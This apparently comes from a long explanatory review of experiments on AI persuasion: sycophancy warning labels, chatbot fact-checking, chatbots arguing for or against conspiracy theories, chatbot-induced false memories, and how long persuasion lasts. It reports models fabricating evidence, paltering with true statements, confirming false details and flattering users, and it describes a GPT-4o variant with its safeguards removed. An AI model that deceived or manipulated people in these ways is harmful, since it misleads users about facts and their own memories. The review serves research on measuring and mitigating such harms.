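These results show that the interventions had a downside. Whether it outweighed the benefit depends on which belief fell further and how much each kind of error matters. In the United States, the researchers surveyed people again a week later and found that both the benefit and the downside had disappeared.

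### Warnings, labels and disclaimers

Newer experiments have tested warnings on AI systems themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's behavior as justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

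The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the other two compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| User's belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
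| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

A company would conclude that the explicit warnings worked if it measured trust, but that they didn't if it measured the user's willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore warn that labels may offer a false sense of protection.

But the contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but it was hardly larger than the effect on people's belief that they were right. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The margins of error for people's belief that they were right include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have had a small but worthwhile effect on that belief. The evidence that the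 longest warning did not make people more willing to make amends is firmer, because it rules out an improvement of 0.15.

The experiment also can't show whether warnings improved discernment, because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. A warning that made people discount flattery might also make them discount a chatbot that correctly told them they had done nothing wrong.

Labels that identify the author of a message seem to have even less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and 92% of them believed what they were told. The labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved,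 how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

A label that says who wrote a message doesn't tell a reader whether the message is true. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes such labels from prompts to think about accuracy. It describes an experiment with 1,393 people in which an accuracy prompt encouraged checking and made people less willing to share health misinformation. To count that as better discernment, researchers would also need to know that people remained willing to share accurate health information.

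A disclaimer can increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took warnings about AI errors as evidence that the system was honest or understood its limits. One said the disclaimer had increased their confidence in the information. Overall, AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust or perceived correctness. Frequent AI users seemed to treat repeated warnings as background text.

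### When added skepticism is worth its cost

Someone could reply that a warning is still worthwhile if it makes people doubt some true claims, provided that falsehoods are common or dangerous enough. Guay and colleagues leave room for this view, since they accept that a safeguard may aim to reduce belief in false news whatever happens to belief in true news. The trade can be written as:

net benefit = (share of claims that are false × fall in belief in them × harm of believing a falsehood) − (share that are true × fall in belief in them × harm of doubting a truth)

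Suppose a warning lowers belief in false claims by 10 points and in true claims by 5. If believing a false claim is as harmful as doubting a true one, the warning does more good than harm when more than a third of claims are false. It would have been worthwhile in the headline experiment, where about half the AI's verdicts were wrong. If only 5% of claims are false, the warning is worthwhile only if believing a false claim is at least 9.5 times as harmful as doubting a true one.

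The reply is a good reason to give falsehoods more weight in some settings, but not to leave true items out of a study, because nobody can calculate the harm a warning does without measuring how much it lowers belief in true claims. The calculation also counts against permanent banners on chatbots that are usually right. Such a banner applies to every answer, including the accurate ones, while a warning shown only on doubtful answers could leave trust in the others unchanged.

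### Skill after the AI is gone

AI can also protect people from misinformation by helping them check the news. Whether it looks useful depends on whether researchers test people with or without the AI.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

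| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with before using it in the same session | +21.3 points |
| New items judged alone after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged before using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The paper's abstract gives the first two results as percentages, but they are percentage points. The gain is also about what you would expect, because the researchers had removed the news items that their system got wrong, so people improved by following advice that was nearly always right.

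The 15.3-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers recruited 105 people but could analyze only 67, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Each person judged about four new items alone per session, so the drop amounts to roughly 0.6 of an item per person. Most importantly, no control group did the same task for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder later items may have contributed to the drop. Accuracy before using the AI also fell by 6.8 points, although this could be due to chance. If that decline had causes unrelated to the AI, only about 8.5 points of the drop could be due to the AI, and some of that could instead be due to tiredness at the end of a session.

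Almost all of the drop came from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If the drop is real, people became more willing to accept fakes rather than more skeptical in general.

Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants as people who doubted the AI at first but came to trust it. These participants often said that it had taught them to spot false information. Someone who relied on their accounts would have recorded a gain in skill that the accuracy scores do not show.

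Rani and colleagues also found that, on fake items, when the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on their own afterwards. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot might build more skill by questioning people than by persuading them.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot of that kind in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged genuine photographs paired with misleading captions. One group worked through five steps with the chatbot, which asked about the image, the evidence and the source before giving a verdict. Others received a written fact-check, links to sources or, in the control group, no help.

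The chatbot immediately improved discernment slightly, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Written fact-checks and links did not detectably improve it, although all three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, when people judged items without help, the chatbot group had no advantage. Its score had fallen by 0.1 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group's, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

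Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline caused by the chatbot. They point to stronger results in India, where the decline also appeared on claims that people had not discussed with the chatbot, and in Singapore, where it appeared only on repeated claims. But the results varied by country and by how the starting point was measured, and the American data showed no consistent effect. With this much data, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a decline of the size it estimated. The study gives good reason to doubt that one conversation builds lasting skill, but only weak evidence that one conversation damages skill.

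The study's discernment score is the average of how close a person's judgment of each item came to the right answer, not the difference between their belief in true and false items. The paper describes the six main items as misinformation in one place and as either true or false in another. If most were false, people could have raised their scores by doubting everything. Some of the chatbot's immediate benefit might then have been general skepticism, which in Hoes and colleagues' American sample also disappeared within a week.

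## Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Rani and colleagues' chatbot tried to persuade people of the right answer, but a chatbot can use the same methods to argue for a wrong one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. After up to ten messages, participants rated their confidence again.

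In all but one of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so persuading someone of a theory nearly always moved them away from the truth. One participant was unsure whether the government uses "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behavior. After the chatbot presented fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99. It fell to 10 after a second chatbot rebutted the evidence.

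### The same experiment on five measures

Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. Each measure below would lead to a different conclusion on its own.

| Measure | Promoting the theory | Debunking it | Conclusion from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief, in points | +13.6 | −12.1 | Both are equally persuasive |
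| People who moved at least 40 points the chatbot's way | 7% | 16% | Debunking is more powerful |
| Change in trust in AI, on a 7-point scale | +0.52 | +0.37 | Promotion is slightly better for trust |
| Rated strength of arguments, out of 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 | Promotion is the better product |
| Belief after a correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | – | Correction undoes the harm |

The average changes differed by about 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 point in favor of debunking to 4.0 points in favor of promotion.

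The average is enough if every extra point of belief does the same harm. But if people act on a theory only when they are nearly sure of it, one person who moves 50 points matters more than ten people who move 5 points each. Costello and colleagues think that promotion convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs more fully. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

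The scale itself may explain part of the difference in large shifts. Participants had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall that far. The average starting belief was about 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. If starting beliefs roughly followed a normal curve, about two-thirds of participants had room to rise by 40 points and about nine-tenths had room to fall by 40. Among people with enough room, about 10% would have moved that far in response to promotion and 18% in response to debunking, so the gap narrows but doesn't disappear.

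The averages also leave out differences between people. In Studies 1 to 3, debunking was less effective relative to promotion among participants already inclined to believe in conspiracies. Promotion may therefore be more effective than debunking with the people most likely to seek out a chatbot that argues for conspiracy theories, though this analysis was exploratory.

### What a control group would add

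The experiments had no control group of people whom nobody tried to persuade, so the finding that promotion and debunking were equally strong depends on an assumption. Let *d* be the average change in belief that would have happened anyway, for instance because people thought about the theory for longer:

effect of promotion = 13.6 − *d*

effect of debunking = 12.1 + *d*

Costello and colleagues assume that *d* is close to zero. Their main evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which a control group discussed an unrelated topic with a chatbot. Belief in that group fell by 1.04% in one study and 2.94% in another, or roughly 1 and 2 points. However, those participants already believed their theories, and undecided people's beliefs may drift more.

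Even a small drift in belief would change how the two effects compare. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, then promotion raised it by 15.6 points and debunking lowered it by only 10.1, which would make promotion clearly stronger. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is more reliable, because any drift affects both groups equally and cancels out.

A control group can also show whether the conversation itself matters. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A debunking chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else and about 6 points more than a static list of the known facts, so the list alone had little effect. None of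 the four experiments made this comparison for chatbots that promote conspiracy theories. If a web page of invented evidence changed people's beliefs just as much, the danger would come from easily produced falsehoods of any kind, not from conversation with a chatbot.

### Users preferred the chatbot that misled them

A company that judged the two chatbots by user feedback would choose the one that promoted conspiracy theories. Participants in Study 1 found it more collaborative than the debunking chatbot and thought its arguments were stronger. They also rated it higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). Study 2, which used the standard GPT-4o, produced similar ratings. In one passage that pools the studies, the paper reports that people rated debunking higher, but this looks like a mistake, since it contradicts the abstract and each study's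 own results.

Participants need not have enjoyed being deceived to give these ratings. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgment while the other chatbot supported it. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the reader, so fabrication raised scores on the question about new information.

Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally biased, although the share of claims that were false was more than twice as high for the chatbot promoting conspiracy theories. Asking users whether a chatbot seemed impartial would not have revealed this difference.

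Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. It rose 0.15 points more after promotion, on a seven-point scale, and in Study 2 the difference was not statistically significant, so the effect on trust is less worrying than it may sound. The ratings of the arguments and of the chatbot's manner are better evidence that satisfaction is a poor proxy for harm.

A chatbot's tone can also raise trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State University experiment in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machines, even when its information was badly wrong. Training a model on ratings from people influenced this way would carry the same risk as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

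### Correction and the choice of baseline

After the final ratings, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. Someone who measured belief only at the beginning and end of the session would conclude that these people had benefited.

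People who were first misled and then corrected can also be compared with the debunking group, who heard only the case against their theory. The debunking group's belief finished 12.1 points below its starting level in Study 1 and 12.9 points below it in Study 2. The people who were misled and then corrected therefore ended with belief about 6 points higher than the debunking group's in Study 1 and about 10 points higher in Study 2.

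Some of that gap may be a lasting effect of the promotion, but some may reflect the design of the correction. The second chatbot focused on the false claims from the earlier conversation, and participants could leave after a single message. Testing a group that received only the corrective conversation would separate the two explanations.

The correction also took place under unusually good conditions. It came immediately, and participants had to pass a check that they understood some of the earlier statements were false. The second chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation and answer it point by point. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled may never find out, and a fact-checker usually has no record of their conversation with the chatbot. Participants also knew by then which answer the researchers considered correct, which may have influenced their ratings.

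After one conversation with the chatbot, people could still be swayed by counterevidence. But because the researchers corrected everyone in the promotion group, they could not find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction. That would require measuring the beliefs of uncorrected participants again days or weeks later.

### What people would post

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on these posts, while promotion had little effect. A researcher who measured only the posts would conclude that a debunking chatbot is very useful and that one promoting conspiracy theories is almost harmless.

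This measure captures a different harm from the belief ratings. A false belief can harm the person who holds it, and a false post can spread the belief to others. The two may not change together. For example, someone whose confidence in a theory rises from 55 to 69 may still not want to endorse it in public, possibly out of concern for their reputation. Costello and colleagues cite work by Altay, Hacquin and Mercier arguing that most people don't share fake news because it would hurt their reputation.

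The result is encouraging about spread, but the effect on belief still matters because people can act on a belief without sharing it, for example by refusing a vaccine. The posts were also hypothetical. Participants had no audience, so they could expect neither embarrassment nor attention, either of which might affect a real post. The researchers cite a study in which people's stated willingness to share political news correlated with what they shared on Twitter, but sharing an existing article is different from writing a post about one's own theory.

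### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

Study 2 tested whether GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards would limit the harm, and they did not. Costello and colleagues measured compliance using an automated evaluator from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a benchmark that counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. The standard model tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

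In Study 3, the researchers also instructed the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments for its assigned side. Another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar, searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Study | Chatbot | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking | Rise in belief from promoting | Fall in belief from debunking |
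|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.55 | 11.0 |

The instruction cut the effect of promotion by about 62% and left debunking about as effective as before, making it more selective than most of the interventions that Hoes and colleagues tested. This result compares Studies 2 and 3, which recruited participants separately instead of randomly assigning them to one study or the other. However, the reduction is large, and the studies otherwise followed the same procedure.

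GPT-4o could avoid many false claims when instructed to, so ignorance can't explain most of the falsehoods in Study 2. The model made them because its instructions permitted lying and rewarded persuasion.

Two changes reduced the effect of promotion. The chatbot became less persuasive when it argued for a theory, and it sometimes failed to argue for the theory at all. An earlier version of Costello and colleagues' paper, which put the overall rise in Study 3 at 4.8 points, reports that the chatbot did not attempt promotion in about 15% of conversations. In many of these, it started on the theory's side but ended up arguing against it as it introduced accurate facts. Belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. The rise in the remaining conversations follows from the overall average:

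4.8 = (0.85 × rise when the chatbot promoted the theory) − (0.15 × 14.4)

The estimated rise in the compliant conversations is about 8 points. Roughly 4 points of the 7-point difference between Studies 2 and 3 therefore came from weaker persuasion, and 3 from conversations in which the chatbot refused or changed sides. The earlier version reports a 67% reduction in persuasiveness in the compliant conversations, but its other figures imply that about 67% of the effect remained.

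A developer who used only one of these measures could misjudge the safeguard. Attempts to promote a theory fell only from 97% to 85%, which would suggest that the instruction to be truthful barely worked. False claims fell by about three-quarters, which would suggest that the problem was almost solved. But when the chatbot given that instruction did promote a theory, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as it was without the instruction.

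The truth instruction protects users only if the person running the chatbot includes it. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop a determined propagandist. The instruction is more promising as a rule that a developer builds into a model.

### Misleading people with true statements

Some of the remaining persuasion came from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could accurately say that governments have run cloud-seeding programs without adding that the trails behind airliners are condensation. A fact-checker would mark that statement as true. Costello and colleagues describe how the truthful chatbot selected suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion.

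Counting false claims can make a less harmful chatbot look worse than a more harmful one. In Study 1, 11.8% of the debunking chatbot's claims were false, twice the rate of the truthful chatbot that promoted theories in Study 3. Yet the debunking chatbot lowered belief in theories that were mostly false by 12.1 points, while the truthful promoter raised such belief by 4.55. False claims are a problem even when they support a true conclusion, but counting them doesn't show whether readers will come to believe a theory more or less.

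The earlier version of the paper also compared promotional conversations by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each study, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. This suggests that the chatbots could raise belief without many falsehoods. It doesn't prove that accurate arguments were just as persuasive as inaccurate ones, because theories with more real evidence may be easier to argue for both accurately and convincingly.

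The result of a fact-check also depends on which claims the researchers include. The earlier version scored a wider set of factual statements and found almost no difference in Study 3, with an average accuracy of 90 when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory and 91 when it debunked one. The later version left out background and commentary and kept about 12 concrete claims per conversation that bore on the theory. The averages were then 85.6 and 89.9, a statistically significant difference that harmless background facts had partly hidden.

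Costello and colleagues cite evidence that Sonar agrees well with human fact-checkers. But even a perfect fact-checker would miss paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, if it scored each statement separately. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for answers that distort the facts without contradicting them, draws on research into selective emphasis, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers. It supplies evidence statements for each scenario, so an evaluator can see what a model left out.

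A study of Facebook shows how much harm a count of falsehoods could miss. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated how posts about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that posts flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation lowered that intention by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged posts that still implied vaccines were harmful lowered it by 2.28 points. One example of an unflagged post was a news story about the rare death of a healthy young person after vaccination.

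Flagged posts were more persuasive to people who saw them, but unflagged posts did more damage because they reached far more people (MIT Sloan, 2024). An experiment that shows every participant one conversation can't measure the harm due to wider reach. If a truth instruction made a promotional chatbot less persuasive but also less likely to be noticed and shut down, the chatbot could reach enough extra people to cancel the benefit.

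### Newer models

Study 4 tested four newer models with their standard safeguards on the remaining 1,272 participants. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, whereas GPT-4o had promoted them readily. But across the models, Costello and colleagues found no consistent evidence that arguing for the truth gave a chatbot an advantage.

Tests on other subjects also show large differences between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for positions on subjects such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed nearly every time. Those topics are more extreme than most conspiracy theories, so a model that refuses to promote terrorism may still argue that the moon landing was faked.

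When models differ this much, an average across them can mislead. Suppose three models each raise belief in a theory by 12 points, and a fourth refuses and leaves belief unchanged. The average rise is 9 points, which matches none of the four. If the fourth model instead argues against the theory and lowers belief by 12 points, the average falls to 6, even though the other three are as persuasive as before.

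Costello and colleagues write the probability that an AI deceives someone as a product:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

GPT-5.2's refusals lower the first term but provide almost no evidence about the second, because a model that refuses could still be very persuasive if someone removed its safeguards, as the researchers had arranged for GPT-4o in Study 1.

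## False memories and political opinions measured again weeks later

Costello and colleagues corrected their misled participants immediately, but Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) left false beliefs uncorrected for a week in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

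One group answered these questions on a survey form, and another typed its answers to a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which commented on their answers. If someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. The control group skipped this stage.

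Everyone then took a memory test, answering on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Chan and colleagues counted each answer above 4 on the five questions about false details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

### A control group that got worse

The table shows the average number of false memories, out of five. The effects and the persistence figures are calculated from these averages.

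| Group | Immediately | One week later | Effect immediately | Effect one week later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | – | – | – |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 81% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 64% |

The difference in false memories between the GPT-4 and control groups shrank by about a third over a week. The GPT-4 group had almost exactly as many false memories as at the start, which Chan and colleagues describe as full persistence, but the control group's nearly doubled. The GPT-4 group had 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group at first and 1.8 times as many a week later.

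People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. In parts of the paper, this figure is wrongly described as the share of users who were misled. The control group, which heard no misleading questions, accepted 10.8% of the details, so the chatbot raised the rate by about 26 percentage points at first and 16 after a week.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than those from surveys, because the number of false memories rose significantly in the survey group but not in either chatbot group. Compared with the control group, however, the survey's effect lasted best, although it was smaller to begin with. With about 50 people per group, none of these percentages is precise. If each person's two scores correlated at about 0.5, the share of the GPT-4 chatbot's effect that persisted could plausibly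 be anywhere from a third to nearly all.

Measured persistence also depends on the choice of control group. The two chatbots asked the same misleading questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of GPT-4's comments. Those comments added 0.48 false memories at first and 0.42 a week later, so 88% of the effect persisted. The effect of the comments therefore seems more durable than that of the scripted questions alone, but the 0.42 has a margin of error of about 0.47, so the effect after a week could be zero.

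### What the memory test may have done

The control group may have got worse because people forgot the video and guessed more. The memory test may also have misled them. Everyone had to say whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, and a week later some people may have remembered the tattoo but not that it came from a question. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of confusion about where a memory came from, but they don't specifically attribute it to the test.

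The two explanations lead to different estimates of the chatbot's lasting effect. If the rise came from ordinary forgetting, the control group shows what would have happened to any witness, and the effect after a week is 0.82. If the test instead caused the whole rise in the control group but added nothing in the GPT-4 group, where people had already heard the false details, an untested control group would have stayed at 0.54. The lasting effect would then be 1.30, with no fading. Another control group, tested only after a week, would help to settle this.

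A steady average doesn't show that the same false memories lasted. People in the control group initially rejected an average of 4.46 of the five false details, and a week later they had gained 0.48 false memories, about 11% of the details they had rejected. If people in the GPT-4 group, who had rejected 3.18, gained new false memories at the same rate, they would have added about 0.34. Their total rose by only 0.02, so about 0.32 of their original 1.82 false memories, or 18%, would have disappeared. To check this, researchers would need to track each answer instead of each person's total.

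### Confidence in the false memories

Chan and colleagues also scored confidence in false memories from 0 to 3, according to how far above the midpoint a person answered.

| Group | Immediately | One week later | Effect immediately | Effect one week later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.48 | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 32% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% |

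Confidence in false memories rose slightly in the GPT-4 group over the week, but it rose more in the control group, so the chatbot's effect shrank. Confidence was still significantly higher in the GPT-4 group, and this effect lasted better than the effect on the number of false memories. Confidence in true memories did not differ detectably between the groups at either time.

The score reflects both how many people had false memories and how confident they were in them. Any answer that counts as a false memory scores at least 1, so the control group could average 0.48 only if people with no false memories counted as zeros. The score therefore rises when more people have a false memory, even if nobody becomes more confident. Researchers could measure confidence separately by comparing only people who had false memories, but those would be different kinds of people in each group, because the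 chatbot gave false memories to people who would otherwise have had none.

### Lasting beliefs and lasting effects

A false belief can last after the effect of the misleading output has gone, and whether the belief or the effect matters more depends on the decision. A court deciding whether to trust a witness a week after a chatbot interview should consider all 1.84 false memories, whatever caused them, while a police force deciding whether to use the chatbot should consider the 0.82 it would add.

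The effect can also grow while the belief fades. Suppose a chatbot spreads a rumor, and news reports gradually show that it is false:

| | Believe the rumor at first | Believe it a month later |
|---|---|---|
| People the chatbot misled | 60% | 45% |
| Control group | 50% | 20% |
| Effect | 10 points | 25 points |

Compared with the control group, the harm has more than doubled, because the chatbot made people slower to accept the correction. This would give a persistence of 250%, which is correct but an odd use of the word. A study that followed only the misled group would instead report that a quarter of the false belief had disappeared.

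### Political opinions after one month and after ten

The longest follow-ups measured political opinions after chatbots had tried to persuade people. Persuading people is different from misleading them, since a chatbot can change someone's view of housing policy with accurate facts, and many political questions have no correct answer. The results therefore show how long AI's influence can last, but not how long false beliefs last.

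Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained, measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The range comes from two rounds of conversations, and the second covered many more issues.

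In the journal version of the study, a static message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation moved them by about 3 points more. If conversations had a similar effect in the follow-up sample, the percentages above mean that between 3 and 4 of the original 9 points remained after a month.

An automated fact-check rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, so people heard both accurate and inaccurate arguments. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, which slightly increased the share of inaccurate claims but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. They did not compare how long the effects of accurate and inaccurate arguments lasted, the comparison that would matter most for misleading output.

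Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer before measuring opinions again. They had people discuss UK policies with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after these conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again.

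| Comparison | Effect immediately, in points | Effect at follow-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with control group | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders with control group | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |
| AI with human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

The 14% is the share of AI's influence that lasted, while the 27%, calculated from the published effects on the same opinions, is the share of its advantage over human persuaders that lasted. The 14% is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

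The two follow-ups suggest that influence fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people kept 39% of the effect each month, only about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The share that remained in 2026 was far larger, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is above 1%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different AI models, issues and participants, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from a one-month follow-up at a constant rate, which would make a long-lasting effect look negligible.

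Participants in the 2026 study more likely lost their new opinions through ordinary forgetting and competing information than by realizing that some claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. Participants could have learned about the errors later, but the effects of human persuaders faded too.

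In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their political views, tried to weaken them, or discussed something non-political. GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not detectably increase it. Whether this reduction is harmful depends on whether the original confidence was justified.

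### An effect that seemed to grow

In a small study at the University of Hong Kong, a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments appeared to get stronger after the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. Participants discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment and four with a chatbot that avoided moral subjects. They rated the scenarios again immediately afterward, and the 47 who returned about two weeks later rated them once more.

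The researchers calculated an index of how far ratings moved in the chatbot's direction, as a proportion of the starting rating. The index rose from 0.087 immediately after the conversation to 0.158 at follow-up, but it also rose for the control scenarios, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, an increase well within the margin of error.

The ratings themselves show no growth when the chatbot argued for leniency, the direction for which the researchers had data from all 47 people:

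| | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenarios | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Extra fall compared with control | – | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The extra fall was the same after the conversation and at the follow-up, so the chatbot's effect persisted, but ratings also dropped further in scenarios it had not tried to influence. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the effect compared with control grew from 1.25 points to 1.52, but that result came from only 26 people, whose ratings did not change significantly between the two measurements.

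Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again (regression to the mean), so some ratings would have moved in the chatbot's direction anyway. The control average doesn't show this, because it combines high ratings that would fall with low ratings that would rise. Teng, Zhong and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem.

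The effect would also have seemed to disappear if the study had used a different outcome measure. Participants rated how severely each person should be punished, and these ratings shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but the overall shift was no longer detectable two weeks later. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to change judgments of immorality, not punishment.

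### People who leave and people who remember their answers

Every follow-up loses some participants, and this can bias the result if those who leave differ from those who return. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 people, and a month later 60 of them still hold the false belief. If 36 of those 60 return, along with 36 of the other 40, the researchers will find the belief in 50% of participants instead of 60%. Suppose also that 72 of the 100 people in a control group return, and 20% of them hold the belief, as in the full control group. The estimated effect will then be 30 points instead of 40, even though 72% of each group returned.

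Equal return rates are therefore reassuring but not sufficient, so it helps to calculate the worst case. Chan and colleagues lost one person from the control group and one from the GPT-4 group, which can't explain much of the 0.82 effect they measured after a week. If the missing control participant had all five false memories and the missing GPT-4 participant had none, the effect would be 0.70. In the opposite case it would be 0.90.

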